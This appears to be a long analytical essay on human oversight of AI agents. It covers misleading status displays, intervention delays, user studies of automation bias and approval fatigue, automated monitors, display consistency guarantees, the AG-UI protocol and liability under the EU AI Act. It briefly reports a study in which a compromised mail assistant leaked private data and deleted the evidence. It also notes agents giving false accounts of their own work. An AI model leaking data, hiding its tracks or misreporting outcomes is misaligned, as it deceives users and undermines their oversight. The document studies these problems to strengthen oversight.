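The steps resemble the conditions for effective supervision that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. A supervisor needs causal power (the ability to change what the system does), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Noticing, understanding and checking depend on epistemic access, and intervening also takes causal power. One example of what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option" is a malfunctioning stop button, because pressing it only seems to make a difference.

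The argument's weakest point is its assumption that users depend on the display. Someone who opens the mailbox on a phone can see the trash filling up, whatever the assistant's window shows. But people look elsewhere when they have a reason to, and a false display often removes the reason. A user might check the mailbox if the window froze, but is less likely to after seeing "Stopped" and moving on to something else.

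| Display | What is true | Step the user loses | What the user is likely to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Read 12 files" | One of the steps deleted a file | Noticing | Keep waiting |
| "Clean up old files?" | The call deletes a folder of photos | Understanding | Press Allow |
| "Keep anything from my landlord", still in the chat | The model no longer receives that line | Understanding | Trust the assistant to obey it |
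| "Waiting for your approval" | Another action is already running | Intervening | Take time to decide |
| "Stopped" | A deletion is still on its way | Intervening and checking | Walk away |
| "Done" | Two deletions failed | Checking | Leave the mailbox unopened |

Preserving one step of oversight does not fix problems in the others. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on the accounts agents give of their own work, cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The choice of method affected how often users came across problem actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

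### How many actions get through

Suppose an agent starts doing the wrong thing. The display shows it d seconds later, the user takes h seconds to react and press Stop, and another c seconds pass before the stop takes effect. If the agent completes r actions per second throughout, the number it completes before the intervention works is

N = r(d + h + c).

Take an assistant that deletes two messages a second, with invented delays of 5.5 seconds for the display, 4 for the user and 1.5 for the stop:

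N = 2 × (5.5 + 4 + 1.5) = 2 × 11 = 22.

The display accounts for half of the delay. Cutting its share to half a second would save ten messages, while a user who reacted twice as fast would save four. In other situations a different term dominates:

| What changes | d | h | c | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 s | 4 s | 1.5 s | 22 |
| The display is 30 seconds behind | 30 s | 4 s | 1.5 s | 71 |
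| The user comes back after five minutes | 5.5 s | 300 s | 1.5 s | 614 |
| Helper agents carry on for 30 seconds after Stop | 5.5 s | 4 s | 30 s | 79 |

A faster display would barely help the user who was away, because the assistant would delete 200 messages in 100 seconds. Only a control that holds deletions before they happen would save the messages. If the helpers keep working after a stop, the company has to repair the stop mechanism. If the agent acts only once a minute, it averages about 0.2 actions in the original 11 seconds, so the user can usually stop it before its next action.

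Four seconds is an optimistic value for h, because some pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator needed several minutes to notice a change. A product can compensate by delaying each action before it takes effect. If every deletion waits ten seconds, the assistant deletes only the two messages it started on in the first of the 11 seconds.

The formula also assumes that the display eventually shows the problem. If the display is false or leaves out deletions, d has no upper limit and the agent may finish the whole job, so a wrong label can do far more damage than one that updates slowly.

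### Older research on supervising machines

These ideas come from research on automation in aircraft and industry, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to AI agents. A central concept in this research is situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who developed the concept, defined it as perceiving the relevant facts about a system, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. A user needs all three to judge an approval request, because they have to know what the agent has done, what it is asking for and what will follow.

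Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, often instead of looking for information themselves. People also monitor a system less closely when it has been reliable. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system does, the less practiced and informed its operator is when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents gradually weakens the skills needed to supervise them. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts, so it is a better basis for expecting the effect than for estimating its size.

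This research suggests that most users will believe a false display. Someone who has seen a hundred accurate "Done" labels has good reason to trust the next one and little practice in spotting a false one.

### What people miss when the display is accurate

Experiments with agents show that people miss a lot even when the information in front of them is true. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others. To supervise, they watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause, leave playing to show approval, or skip ahead in to show an objection.

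Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. The avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% for ticked boxes, but fell from 40% to 25% for sites that falsely implied users had to register. Each rate comes from only about 11 people. Some of the improvement may be due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it was the most careful of six agents.

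Participants noticed manipulation less often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone, reporting none in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of solo tasks. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one "did not even see other ones". Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

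*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned their agent against them. In one of nine scenarios, a mail assistant sent out private information and deleted the evidence. The 303 participants each did three tasks without knowing that the study was about security, then answered whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified an attack, although about three quarters had said beforehand that they felt confident they could spot problems with AI.

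A reminder beside every reply raised the 8.6% to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the difference between the reminder and the alert is uncertain. Knowing that a task was risky didn't help much either. Participants rated a medical task the most dangerous but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

People also approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do examine some proposals closely.

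Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests, but the decline matches what research on automation would predict.

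### Does accuracy matter if people barely look?

These results support the objection that correcting the text on other requests may change very little if 86% of people approve a dangerous command printed in front of them.

But people who skip long text still act on short signals. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily spotted faults that made the automatic checks fail, but fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that the checks missed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions they got wrong. One explained that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct".

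The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass was accurate but proved little. Participants still treated a pass as a reason to finish. A false green tick would probably mislead them at least as much, so it is especially important that these small signals are accurate.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required checks, such as rerunning an example. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could reveal the fault, and in 30 of those they recognized the fault. The people who ran a revealing test may have been more careful to begin with, but they could usually interpret true evidence once they had it.

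A visible failure also made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

An accurate display does not help a user who never looks at it, and only limits on the agent itself can. Most people read some of what they are shown but not all of it, and the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' approval study refused more harmful actions when the approval request included more information.

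### Can automated monitors do the supervising?

Another objection is that people no longer need to watch, because software does it better. The strongest evidence for this comes from the same Anthropic experiment, in which the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that the check let through. The check also performed equally well however long the session lasted.

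Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and people who choose auto mode may use Claude Code differently. Even so, the gap in the experiment is too large to dismiss. An automatic check now looks more reliable than manual approval for recognizing dangerous commands during a long session.

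A monitor still needs accurate, complete records. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor only part of the record of an agent's actions, the share of multi-step violations it caught fell from 86% to 64%. The monitor could block every action it was unsure about, but then agents completed only 77% of the harmless tasks. Anthropic improved its own check mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The check is also now given information about whether there is unsaved work before a command that could discard it. If that information were out of date, the check could approve a command that discards work, just as a person would.

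The records also have to include what the user wanted. Deleting an email from a landlord looks like ordinary tidying, so a monitor can flag it as a mistake only if it has the user's instruction to keep the email. If the monitor reads the same shortened conversation as the model, that instruction may be missing.

Monitors also return some decisions to people. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals if it can't make progress. The user then has to judge an unusual situation after perhaps hours of not following the work, which is an example of Bainbridge's irony. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People will do these reviews less often than before and will depend more on the display to catch up.

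### Does more detail make people less careful?

A third worry is that correcting every omission would fill the screen and leave people paying less attention. In Hossain and colleagues' study, average workload scores on a standard questionnaire rose from 27 with a short request to about 43 with the fullest versions.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants found the agent's record of its steps long and repetitive, and they missed small errors with real consequences. For the last study, the researchers designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

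People who correctly spotted an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%, and the study was too small to show whether it improved at all. But the extra information in the new interface made some people more confident in wrong answers. Among those who missed an error, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

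This is a good argument against showing everything, but it doesn't justify showing something false. "Stopping" takes about as much space as "Stopped", and "15 messages deleted" is shorter than many reassuring summaries. Wrong entries also caused some of the problems in these studies. One participant, who was ordering a pizza and two side dishes, believed a log that listed three items in the cart when there were only two. In the last study, the new interface based its green check marks on the agent's own account, so it could mark a requirement as met when it wasn't.

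Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these incorrect marks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. If so, accuracy matters more when a display is clear and well organized, because people are more likely to believe it.

### Blame when the display was false

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person helped cause it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Ana, who allowed "Clean up old files?" and lost her photos, caused the deletion but didn't know what she was approving. A user who pressed Stop in time and saw "Stopped" understood the danger but couldn't prevent the harm. In both cases, the display or the mechanism behind it left one of the conditions for blame unmet.

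A user who never reads requests is harder to judge. Suppose Ana would have pressed Allow whatever the request said. The false wording then didn't affect her decision, so it seems odd to excuse her because of it. But her carelessness didn't cause the loss, since reading the request would not have saved her photos. If an attentive person who saw the same screen would have done the same thing, the blame for the loss belongs mainly to whoever controlled the wording.

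If the request had named the photo folder, Ana would bear much more of the blame. Even then, it would matter whether it was the first request she had received that day or the sixtieth, because the company decides how many to send. Users can also share the blame if they ignore what they already know. Someone who has seen Stop fail repeatedly and still lets the agent work on files without a backup has accepted part of the risk.

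Companies often warn users that AI can make mistakes and ask them to check its work. Such a warning shifts little of the blame for a false display onto users, because it doesn't identify which line is wrong. In Li and colleagues' study, only 24% of the people who received a general warning at the start noticed it. Mitchell and colleagues add that products include instructions to review and double-check, but almost none of the tools users would need to do it well.

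Users may blame themselves for a bad outcome even when software has limited their choices. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose each response. The software gave some people only one option and others two, four or six. People with one option felt less responsible for a crash than the rest, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

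Everyone gave these ratings after a final flight that crashed no matter what they chose. Having several buttons seems to make people feel responsible even when none would have helped. The study measured only how responsible people felt, and no one faced real consequences. But it suggests that a user with a useless Stop button may accept blame that belongs to the people who built or deployed the system. Faas and colleagues warn that a supervisor without real control can become a scapegoat.

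Tang and colleagues describe the "responsibility vacuum" that arises when nobody has agreed in advance who answers for an agent's mistakes. Deciding who is responsible afterwards requires evidence of what the user could have known. A log of tool calls can record that Ana pressed Allow and that the folder disappeared a second later, but unless it also records the wording of the request, nobody can tell from it what she thought she was allowing.

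## Guarantees a deployer could give

Many of the faults described so far arise because a product keeps several records of one job and shows the user only one. Engineers who store copies of the same data on several machines have a similar problem. They deal with it through consistency models, which are promises about exactly which inconsistent results a user may see. A display is one more copy, so a deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system in front of users) could make similar promises about it.

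### Promises about copies of data

Herlihy and Wing, in *Linearizability* (1990), defined one of the strictest of these promises. Every operation has a request and a reply, and it must appear to take effect at a single instant between the two. More exactly, take a record of requests and replies. The record is linearizable if one can add replies to some of the unanswered requests, and discard the others, so that

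1. the remaining operations give the results they would give if they ran one at a time in some order S, and
2. S puts operation A before operation B whenever the reply to A came before the request for B.

Their examples use a queue, where items must leave in the order they joined. If one program adds x and receives a reply before another program adds y, x must come out first. But a program may take x out before the reply to "add x" has arrived, because a request can take effect before it is answered.

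For the inbox assistant, linearizability means that once "15 messages deleted" appears, nobody who opens the mailbox on any device will find those messages. A phone may show them as gone slightly before the laptop reports the deletion, but it must not still list them if it loads the inbox a minute after that report. For Stop, linearizability means that nothing more happens once "Stopped" appears. The product in the earlier timeline broke this guarantee because the label appeared after 20 milliseconds and the deletion took effect after 1,100.

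Herlihy and Wing also proved that a system is linearizable exactly when each object in it is. A deployer can therefore check the mail account and the list of running jobs separately. But reading the inbox count and then the trash count takes two operations, so their sum can still be wrong unless the mail service returns both counts in a single read.

Linearizability can be slow because a reply may have to wait for other machines. Researchers on Xerox PARC's Bayou project proposed four weaker promises, called session guarantees, for mobile computers that were often offline. These promises cover only what one user does and sees.

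| Session guarantee | Promise about an AI product | Kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | A change the user makes applies to everything that follows | The user adds the landlord to a "keep" list, and the assistant's next step uses it | The list on screen includes the landlord while the assistant works from the old list |
| Monotonic reads | The display never returns to an earlier state | A count of deletions goes from 12 to 15 and stays there | The window reconnects to another server and the count drops back to 12 |
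| Writes follow reads | An instruction never reaches the agent before the information the user was responding to | The user sees a new email and writes "keep that one", and the agent already has the email | The agent reads the instruction beside an older list and keeps the wrong email |
| Monotonic writes | Instructions take effect in the order the user gave them | "Delete the newsletters" and then "leave them" ends with the newsletters left alone | The messages arrive in reverse order and the newsletters go |

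Sample code in assistant-ui's *AG-UI Protocol*, a guide for a toolkit that draws agent interfaces, shows how easily a product could break the "read your writes" guarantee. Users press a button to tell a research agent to prefer financial filings. The screen changes immediately, but the agent receives the change only with its next run. The sample avoids a mismatch with one line that disables the button while the agent is working. Without that line, users could select a preference that doesn't affect the current run.

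Session guarantees are easier to provide than linearizability. Bailis's *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* says a system can keep most of them and still answer every request when its servers lose contact with one another. For example, the servers can stop a display from reverting to older data by withholding each change until all of them have it. Guaranteeing that users see their own changes is harder, because each user has to stay with a server that already has those changes. A product that moves users between servers would have to show "Reconnecting" when it can't reach such a server.

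Bounded staleness guarantees that no value on the screen is more than b seconds old, where b is the bound in the definition of a faithful display. The window can enforce this with its own clock, which is more reliable than using time stamps from another machine, because the two clocks may disagree. If the window sends a status request at time t₀, any answer describes the system at t₀ or later, so at a later time t the status is at most t − t₀ old. When t − t₀ passes b and no newer answer has come, the window can gray out the label and add "last confirmed 40 seconds ago". It needs no message from the harness to do this, so the warning works even when the connection is dead. A product that waits for a "connection lost" event before showing the warning can leave an old label up indefinitely.

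### Six promises about the display

A deployer could turn these ideas into six promises:

1. The display shows "Stopped" only when every process and helper agent in the job has ended, and it lists any outside request whose outcome is still unknown. Until then it shows "Stopping".
2. Every action that the display shows as started ends there as finished, failed, not run or unknown.
3. No status stays on the screen for longer than its staleness bound without a mark that it may be out of date.
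4. When words the user wrote leave the text the model reads, the display marks the message they came from.
5. Every reply carries the name of the model that wrote it.
6. When the user approves an action, the harness runs exactly that action, at most once.

The four endings in the second promise need definitions, or a company could keep the promise by using the terms loosely. "Finished" should mean that the tool or a later check has confirmed the effect. "Failed" should mean that the action has ended without its full effect, and the label should show the part that did happen, such as "Failed: 8 of 15 messages deleted". "Not run" should mean that the action had no effect and can no longer have one. "Unknown" should cover everything else. Joshi's harness distinguishes 21 outcomes for a tool call, but a user needs only these four because each calls for a different next step: carry on, deal with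 what is left, try again, or check first.

*Agentao* has a similar rule for its log. For every tool call p that runs, the log must contain a permission decision, a start and an end, in that order:

e_decision ≺ e_start ≺ e_end.

The log can record the end of an action only as a completion or a failure. If the reply to a payment gets lost, the harness has to record one of the two even though either could be true, and a display built from that log will show the same guess.

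The fourth promise can also be stated exactly. Every user message on the screen must either appear word for word in the latest request to the model or be marked on the screen. A summary doesn't count, because it can turn "suggest what to delete" into "delete".

These promises limit what the product adds around the model's statements, which is the part a deployer controls. They don't guarantee that the statements themselves are true.

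### Why "unknown" has to be allowed

*The Law of Stop* (2026) examines six places where someone could halt a running agent, from its access to tools down to the power supply. Halting it at any of them doesn't undo what it has already done in other systems. So although a deployer can promise that nothing new will start after the screen shows "Stopped", it can't promise that the user's mailbox is unchanged.

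A lost connection imposes another limit, which computer scientists explain with the two generals problem. Two armies can win only if they attack together, but their generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general sends "attack at dawn" but can't rely on the plan until a confirmation arrives. The other sends the confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived, so he wants confirmation too.

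No exchange of messages, however long, can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose one could, and take the shortest exchange that does. The sender of its last message can't tell whether the message arrived, so that general must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, or the armies would not attack together. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

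The problem is milder when a harness pays a bill. Suppose the assistant sends a bank the request "pay €120 to the plumber" and gets no reply for 30 seconds.

| | The request was lost | The reply was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bank receive the request? | No | Yes |
| Did the bank move the money? | No | Yes |
| What the harness observes | A timeout | A timeout |
| Result if the assistant pays again | The plumber gets €120 | The plumber gets €240 |
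| Result if the assistant gives up | The plumber gets nothing | The plumber gets €120 |

If the display shows "Failed" after a payment times out, a careful user will pay again, which is a mistake if the bank has already moved the money. If it shows "Paid", the user will do nothing, which is a mistake if the bank hasn't moved it. Knowing the odds wouldn't prevent these mistakes. If the bank had moved the money in 30 of every 100 such timeouts, always paying again would pay 30 bills twice, and never paying again would leave 70 unpaid.

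Wang states the general condition. Let h and h′ be two histories that look the same through the tool, and let A(h) be the set of next steps that are safe after h. The agent is stuck when

A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅,

because no step is safe in both cases. Looking up the payment makes the histories look different. An identifier that the bank accepts only once, such as "invoice-2041", makes it safe to send the request again, which pays the plumber if the first request was lost and otherwise just returns the original confirmation. The harness has to store the identifier before the first attempt. If it makes up a new one for each attempt, the bank will treat them as separate payments.

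Wang repeated part of the experiment with a database that keeps its records on disk. Ordinary tools produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe changes, while tools designed to be safe to repeat produced none. The numbers are small, but the benefit also appeared outside the simulation used for the main tests.

A lookup can also be misleading. If the harness checks with the bank one second after the timeout and finds no payment, the original request may still be waiting in a queue and go through a minute later. The harness can therefore safely report "not run" only if the request carried an expiry time that has passed, or if the bank agrees to refuse any request with that identifier from now on.

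The harness's problem is easier than the generals' because the harness needs only one answer from the bank, and the bank doesn't need confirmation that the answer arrived. The "unknown" status is therefore usually temporary, although nobody can promise when the answer will come. Until then, the display could read: "We don't know yet whether the €120 payment went through. Please don't pay again. Next check at 14:05."

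Models also differ in how readily they report uncertainty. In Wang's tests with false reports from tools, wrong final claims fell by 35 percentage points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro when the models had a way to check the outcome. It made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reports were already cautious enough to avoid such claims. The deployer can't count on every model being this cautious, so the harness should set the label.

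A deployer could abuse the fourth ending by showing "unknown" whenever finding out was inconvenient. To prevent that, it could publish how often the label appears and how long it lasts. A payment still marked "unknown" after a week suggests nobody has checked.

### What the promises cost and how to test them

| Promise | Main cost | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "Stopped" is confirmed | The label appears later | Press Stop during a reply, a tool call, an approval request and a retry, then look for any later request, process or effect |
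| Every action has an ending | Engineers must handle every kind of interruption | Make the second of two parallel calls finish first, then kill the harness partway through a job and compare the screen with the mailbox |
| No unmarked old status | More status traffic, and needless warnings on poor connections | Disconnect the network during a job and time how long the label stays unmarked |
| Lost words carry a mark | More clutter in long chats | Use a summarizer that drops everything and count the unmarked messages |
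| Replies name their model | A little space, and reliance on the provider's record | Make the main model fail and compare each label with the provider's record |
| The approved action runs | Extra requests when details change, and some waiting | Change one character of the action after approval and see whether it runs |

Confirming a stop doesn't make the button respond more slowly. In the earlier timeline, "Stopping" could still appear after 20 milliseconds, and "Stopped" would replace it after six seconds. But if a tool server never replied, "Stopping" would stay on the screen forever. To avoid this, the harness could show "Stopped; one deletion unknown" after a set time, say 30 seconds, if everything it controls has ended.

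If an external gate, like the one in *Stop Means Stop*, holds only selected actions, harmless lookups don't have to wait for an approval. A second consequential action still has to wait until the user decides, but approval requests are meant to cause that delay.

Marks for lost words could become a nuisance, since a long job may go through dozens of compactions. The harness can reduce their number by carrying the user's own words forward, since words that are kept need no mark. If it carries forward only an extractor's rewording of an instruction, the promise as written still requires a mark, but the user can open the reworded version from that mark and correct it.

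Guaranteeing that every action gets an ending probably takes the most engineering. Joshi found 62 points at which the code that runs a turn could leave its current step or stop altogether. The full test suite reached all 62, and tests that deliberately caused faults reached 61 of them. A set of 65 scenarios for comparing the harness's different ways of running reached only 16. A company that mainly tests jobs that go well could therefore miss most of the places where an action might be left without an ending.

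Joshi caused faults on demand using a scripted stand-in for the model provider, a relay that could delay or cut the connection, and a fake clock that simulated minutes of waiting in milliseconds. These tools suit most of the tests in the table.

Faults in stopping often depend on timing, so one clean run proves little. Joshi recommends repeating the most delicate stop tests 30 times. If a fault occurs in one run out of ten, the chance that it never appears in 30 runs is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it occurs in one run out of a hundred, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, and a deployer would need roughly 300 runs to reduce it to 5%. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten runs of the whole group, and Joshi found no cause.

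A test must also be able to fail. Joshi planted small mistakes in a copy of the code to see whether the tests would detect them. Swapping the order of two parallel results, for example, made 20 comparisons fail. Finally, some tests must read the screen itself. Joshi's unit tests passed while the installed program was wrong, in one case because the test checked for outdated wording, and in another because the program showed the user a sentence meant for the model.

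### Protocols that keep the agent and the display in step

A company can connect its agent to the application people use through an existing protocol, AG-UI, rather than designing its own. AG-UI sends text, tool calls, state and progress to the application in one ordered stream of events, with no side channel. These details come from the draft of version 1.0, and a later edition already lists changes for 1.1.

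AG-UI's *Snapshots and Deltas* describes how the two sides share a changing value, such as a count of deleted messages. A snapshot sends the whole value and replaces whatever the application had. A delta sends only a change, such as "replace 12 with 15", which the application makes to its own copy.

The AG-UI protocol supports several of the promises. Its connection rules require events to arrive complete and in order, which prevents an old count from overwriting a newer one within a run. The application must also be able to tell whether a stream ended properly or broke off. AG-UI forbids an application to present a cancelled run as having succeeded or failed. If the application only closes the connection, the run counts as cut short, not cancelled.

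But the copies can still stop matching. A delta may refer to a part of the value that the application's copy doesn't have. The application must then keep its old value and issue a warning detailed enough to diagnose the fault, but it doesn't have to show the user that the value is out of date. The agent's side "should" send a fresh snapshot if it learns of the problem or can't rule it out, but it isn't strictly required to, so the screen could keep showing 12.

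The error can then reach the agent, because in AG-UI the application sends its copy of the state with the next run and the agent starts from that copy. If no snapshot has corrected the count, the next run could start with 12 deletions on record when there were 15. AG-UI's developer documentation describes this mechanism as creating a "seamless shared context", which is more than the draft rules require.

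Two identical copies can both be wrong about the mailbox, because the protocol compares them only with each other and not with the outside world. Some products deliberately update the display before the system acts. Microsoft's *State Management* describes "predictive updates", which change the shared state while the model is still writing the tool call. This works well for a draft that the user is watching develop. If a product did the same with a count of deleted messages, the count would rise before any message was deleted.

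The rules for shared state also set no maximum age, so a deployer has to add the staleness bound. AG-UI's own fields don't include the model's name, according to TanStack's *Event metadata*, which describes how one toolkit sends it as extra metadata. An application that doesn't look for that metadata has no model name to show.

Cancel requests have the same limits in AG-UI as in the protocols described earlier. An AG-UI server from trpc-group returns "200 OK" once it has triggered a cancellation, which is too early for the display to show "Stopped". Under AG-UI, applications also treat a run that ends without a stated outcome as completed normally, so a program written before the outcome field existed could pause for the user's input and appear to have finished.

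For approvals, AG-UI keeps the call the agent proposed, the user's decision with any edits, and the result. The agent doesn't send the call again when it resumes, so someone checking the record has to combine the proposal and the edits to work out which call should have run. The three entries alone don't prove that this call ran. A deployer who wants to guarantee that it did would need the harness to record the exact call it executed, or use a signed approval.

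Protocols for tools leave similar gaps. Wang notes that the Model Context Protocol's extension for long-running jobs lets a harness look up a job after a crash. But the protocol doesn't specify whether repeating a particular payment is safe, or what evidence would show that the payment went through. Only the bank, or whoever builds the tool for it, can supply those answers.

### How far one harness gets

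Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* ends with a checklist of 30 items, each with one or more conditions that a builder can test. Joshi applied it to one harness, Crewroom, which Joshi had built. Of the 30 items, 11 held, 14 did not and 5 were untested.

| Part of the checklist | Hold | Do not hold | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a turn runs and ends | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| What happens when things fail | 2 | 3 | 0 |
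| What the harness tells the model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored state, stopping and restarting | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Permission and trust | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| What the person sees | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 14 | 5 |

The assessment doesn't fully confirm any of the six promises. The promise about stopping failed because a command kept running after Ctrl-C. Every tool call received exactly one result, but the result was false for the command that was reported as timed out and later finished. When the provider stayed silent, the output showed nothing for the first 300 seconds. In other runs, the countdown to the next reconnection rose from 4 minutes 43 seconds to 5 minutes.

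The assessment left the remaining three promises largely unchecked. Joshi triggered a summary but didn't examine which of the user's words it kept. The promise about backup models holds, but the assessment didn't check its condition that the harness label those models' replies. Only Joshi's earlier tests cover that condition. The promise about approval requests was not tested because the mode Joshi ran has none.

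The score is a rough measure of the harness. Joshi wrote the checklist, chose the scoring rule and did the scoring, and no second person checked the results. Most scenarios ran once, in a mode without a window, against a scripted provider and on a route other than the harness's main one. The rule was also strict, since one counterexample fails an item and a single fault can fail several. The 14 failures come from 12 separate observations. For four items on permissions and trust, Joshi published only the verdicts, so readers can't judge the evidence.

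Someone grading their own product has a reason to be lenient, so the 14 failures are more believable than the 11 passes. Joshi marks ten items to do first, including stopping, timeouts and true waiting times. Only two of those ten hold: each tool call gets exactly one result, and the log survives a crash. This harness has 1,126 test files, and its builder had thought about these rules enough to write them down. A team that has never written them down may well keep fewer of them, but Joshi didn't publish the checklist results for the two other harnesses tested, so there are no scores to compare.

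## Who owes these guarantees

Joshi built Crewroom alone and could fix most of its faults alone. In most commercial products, several companies each control part of what the screen shows, and often only some of them can correct a false label.

### A refund that goes through after Stop

Suppose an online shop gives its staff an AI assistant for handling returns. The shop rents it from a software company, which built the harness and uses another company's model. An employee asks the assistant to issue an €80 refund, notices that it has picked the wrong order, and presses Stop. The screen immediately shows "Refund cancelled", but the request had already reached the payment company half a second earlier, and the customer gets the money.

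| Party | Could it have prevented the false label? | What it could have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | No, its model had already written the refund request | How often the model misreports whether an action worked |
| Harness maker (the software company) | Yes, by showing "Stop requested" until it knew the outcome | That Stop doesn't recall refunds already sent |
| Tool operator (the payment company) | No, the label appeared before anyone asked it | Whether it can recall a refund, and whether this one went through |
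| Deployer (the shop) | Only by testing Stop beforehand and insisting on a fix | That staff should check the payment account after pressing Stop |
| User (the employee) | No | Nothing, because the employee didn't know |

The payment company could have prevented the refund, for instance by holding every refund for a minute, but an accurate label doesn't require that.

Small changes to the case would shift responsibility. If the payment company had replied "cancelled" and then paid anyway, it would be at fault, because the harness would have accurately relayed a false report. If the model had written "I've cancelled the refund" in its reply, the model provider would share the blame, although the harness could still have added a correction from its own records.

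This suggests dividing the duties according to what each party controls. The harness maker owes accurate labels, the tool operator owes a way to find out what happened, and the model provider owes honest information about the model's reliability. The shop can't rewrite the label, but it chose the product, and its staff have no dealings with the other companies, so it should answer to its staff for the whole system and recover its losses from its suppliers by contract. A small shop can't test everything, but it can try to cancel a €1 refund before letting staff use the assistant.

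One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic makes both the model and the harness in Claude Code, so it can't blame a supplier for a wrong label there.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity, as quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. In the refund case, the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. A company that sells an inbox assistant directly to the public is a provider, and someone who uses it for personal purposes is not a deployer.

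Three articles affect displays. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design systems that people can effectively oversee, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Overseers must be able to monitor the system, notice malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer to carry out, and they apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

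According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider's instructions must be complete and correct, and must describe the system's limitations and oversight measures. A provider that knows its Stop button can't recall a sent email should therefore include that in the instructions. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates certain serious risks. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, but neither article requires those logs to record what the screen showed.

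All three articles apply only to high-risk systems. According to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), these include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and some AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. A refund or inbox assistant would not normally qualify. The Act's main duty for ordinary chatbots and agents is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains. That duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but it doesn't cover whether Stop works.

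The high-risk rules were due to start on the same day. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. It left the text of Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A product that changes every week could lose this exemption, and companies and regulators may disagree about when many small updates add up to a significant change.

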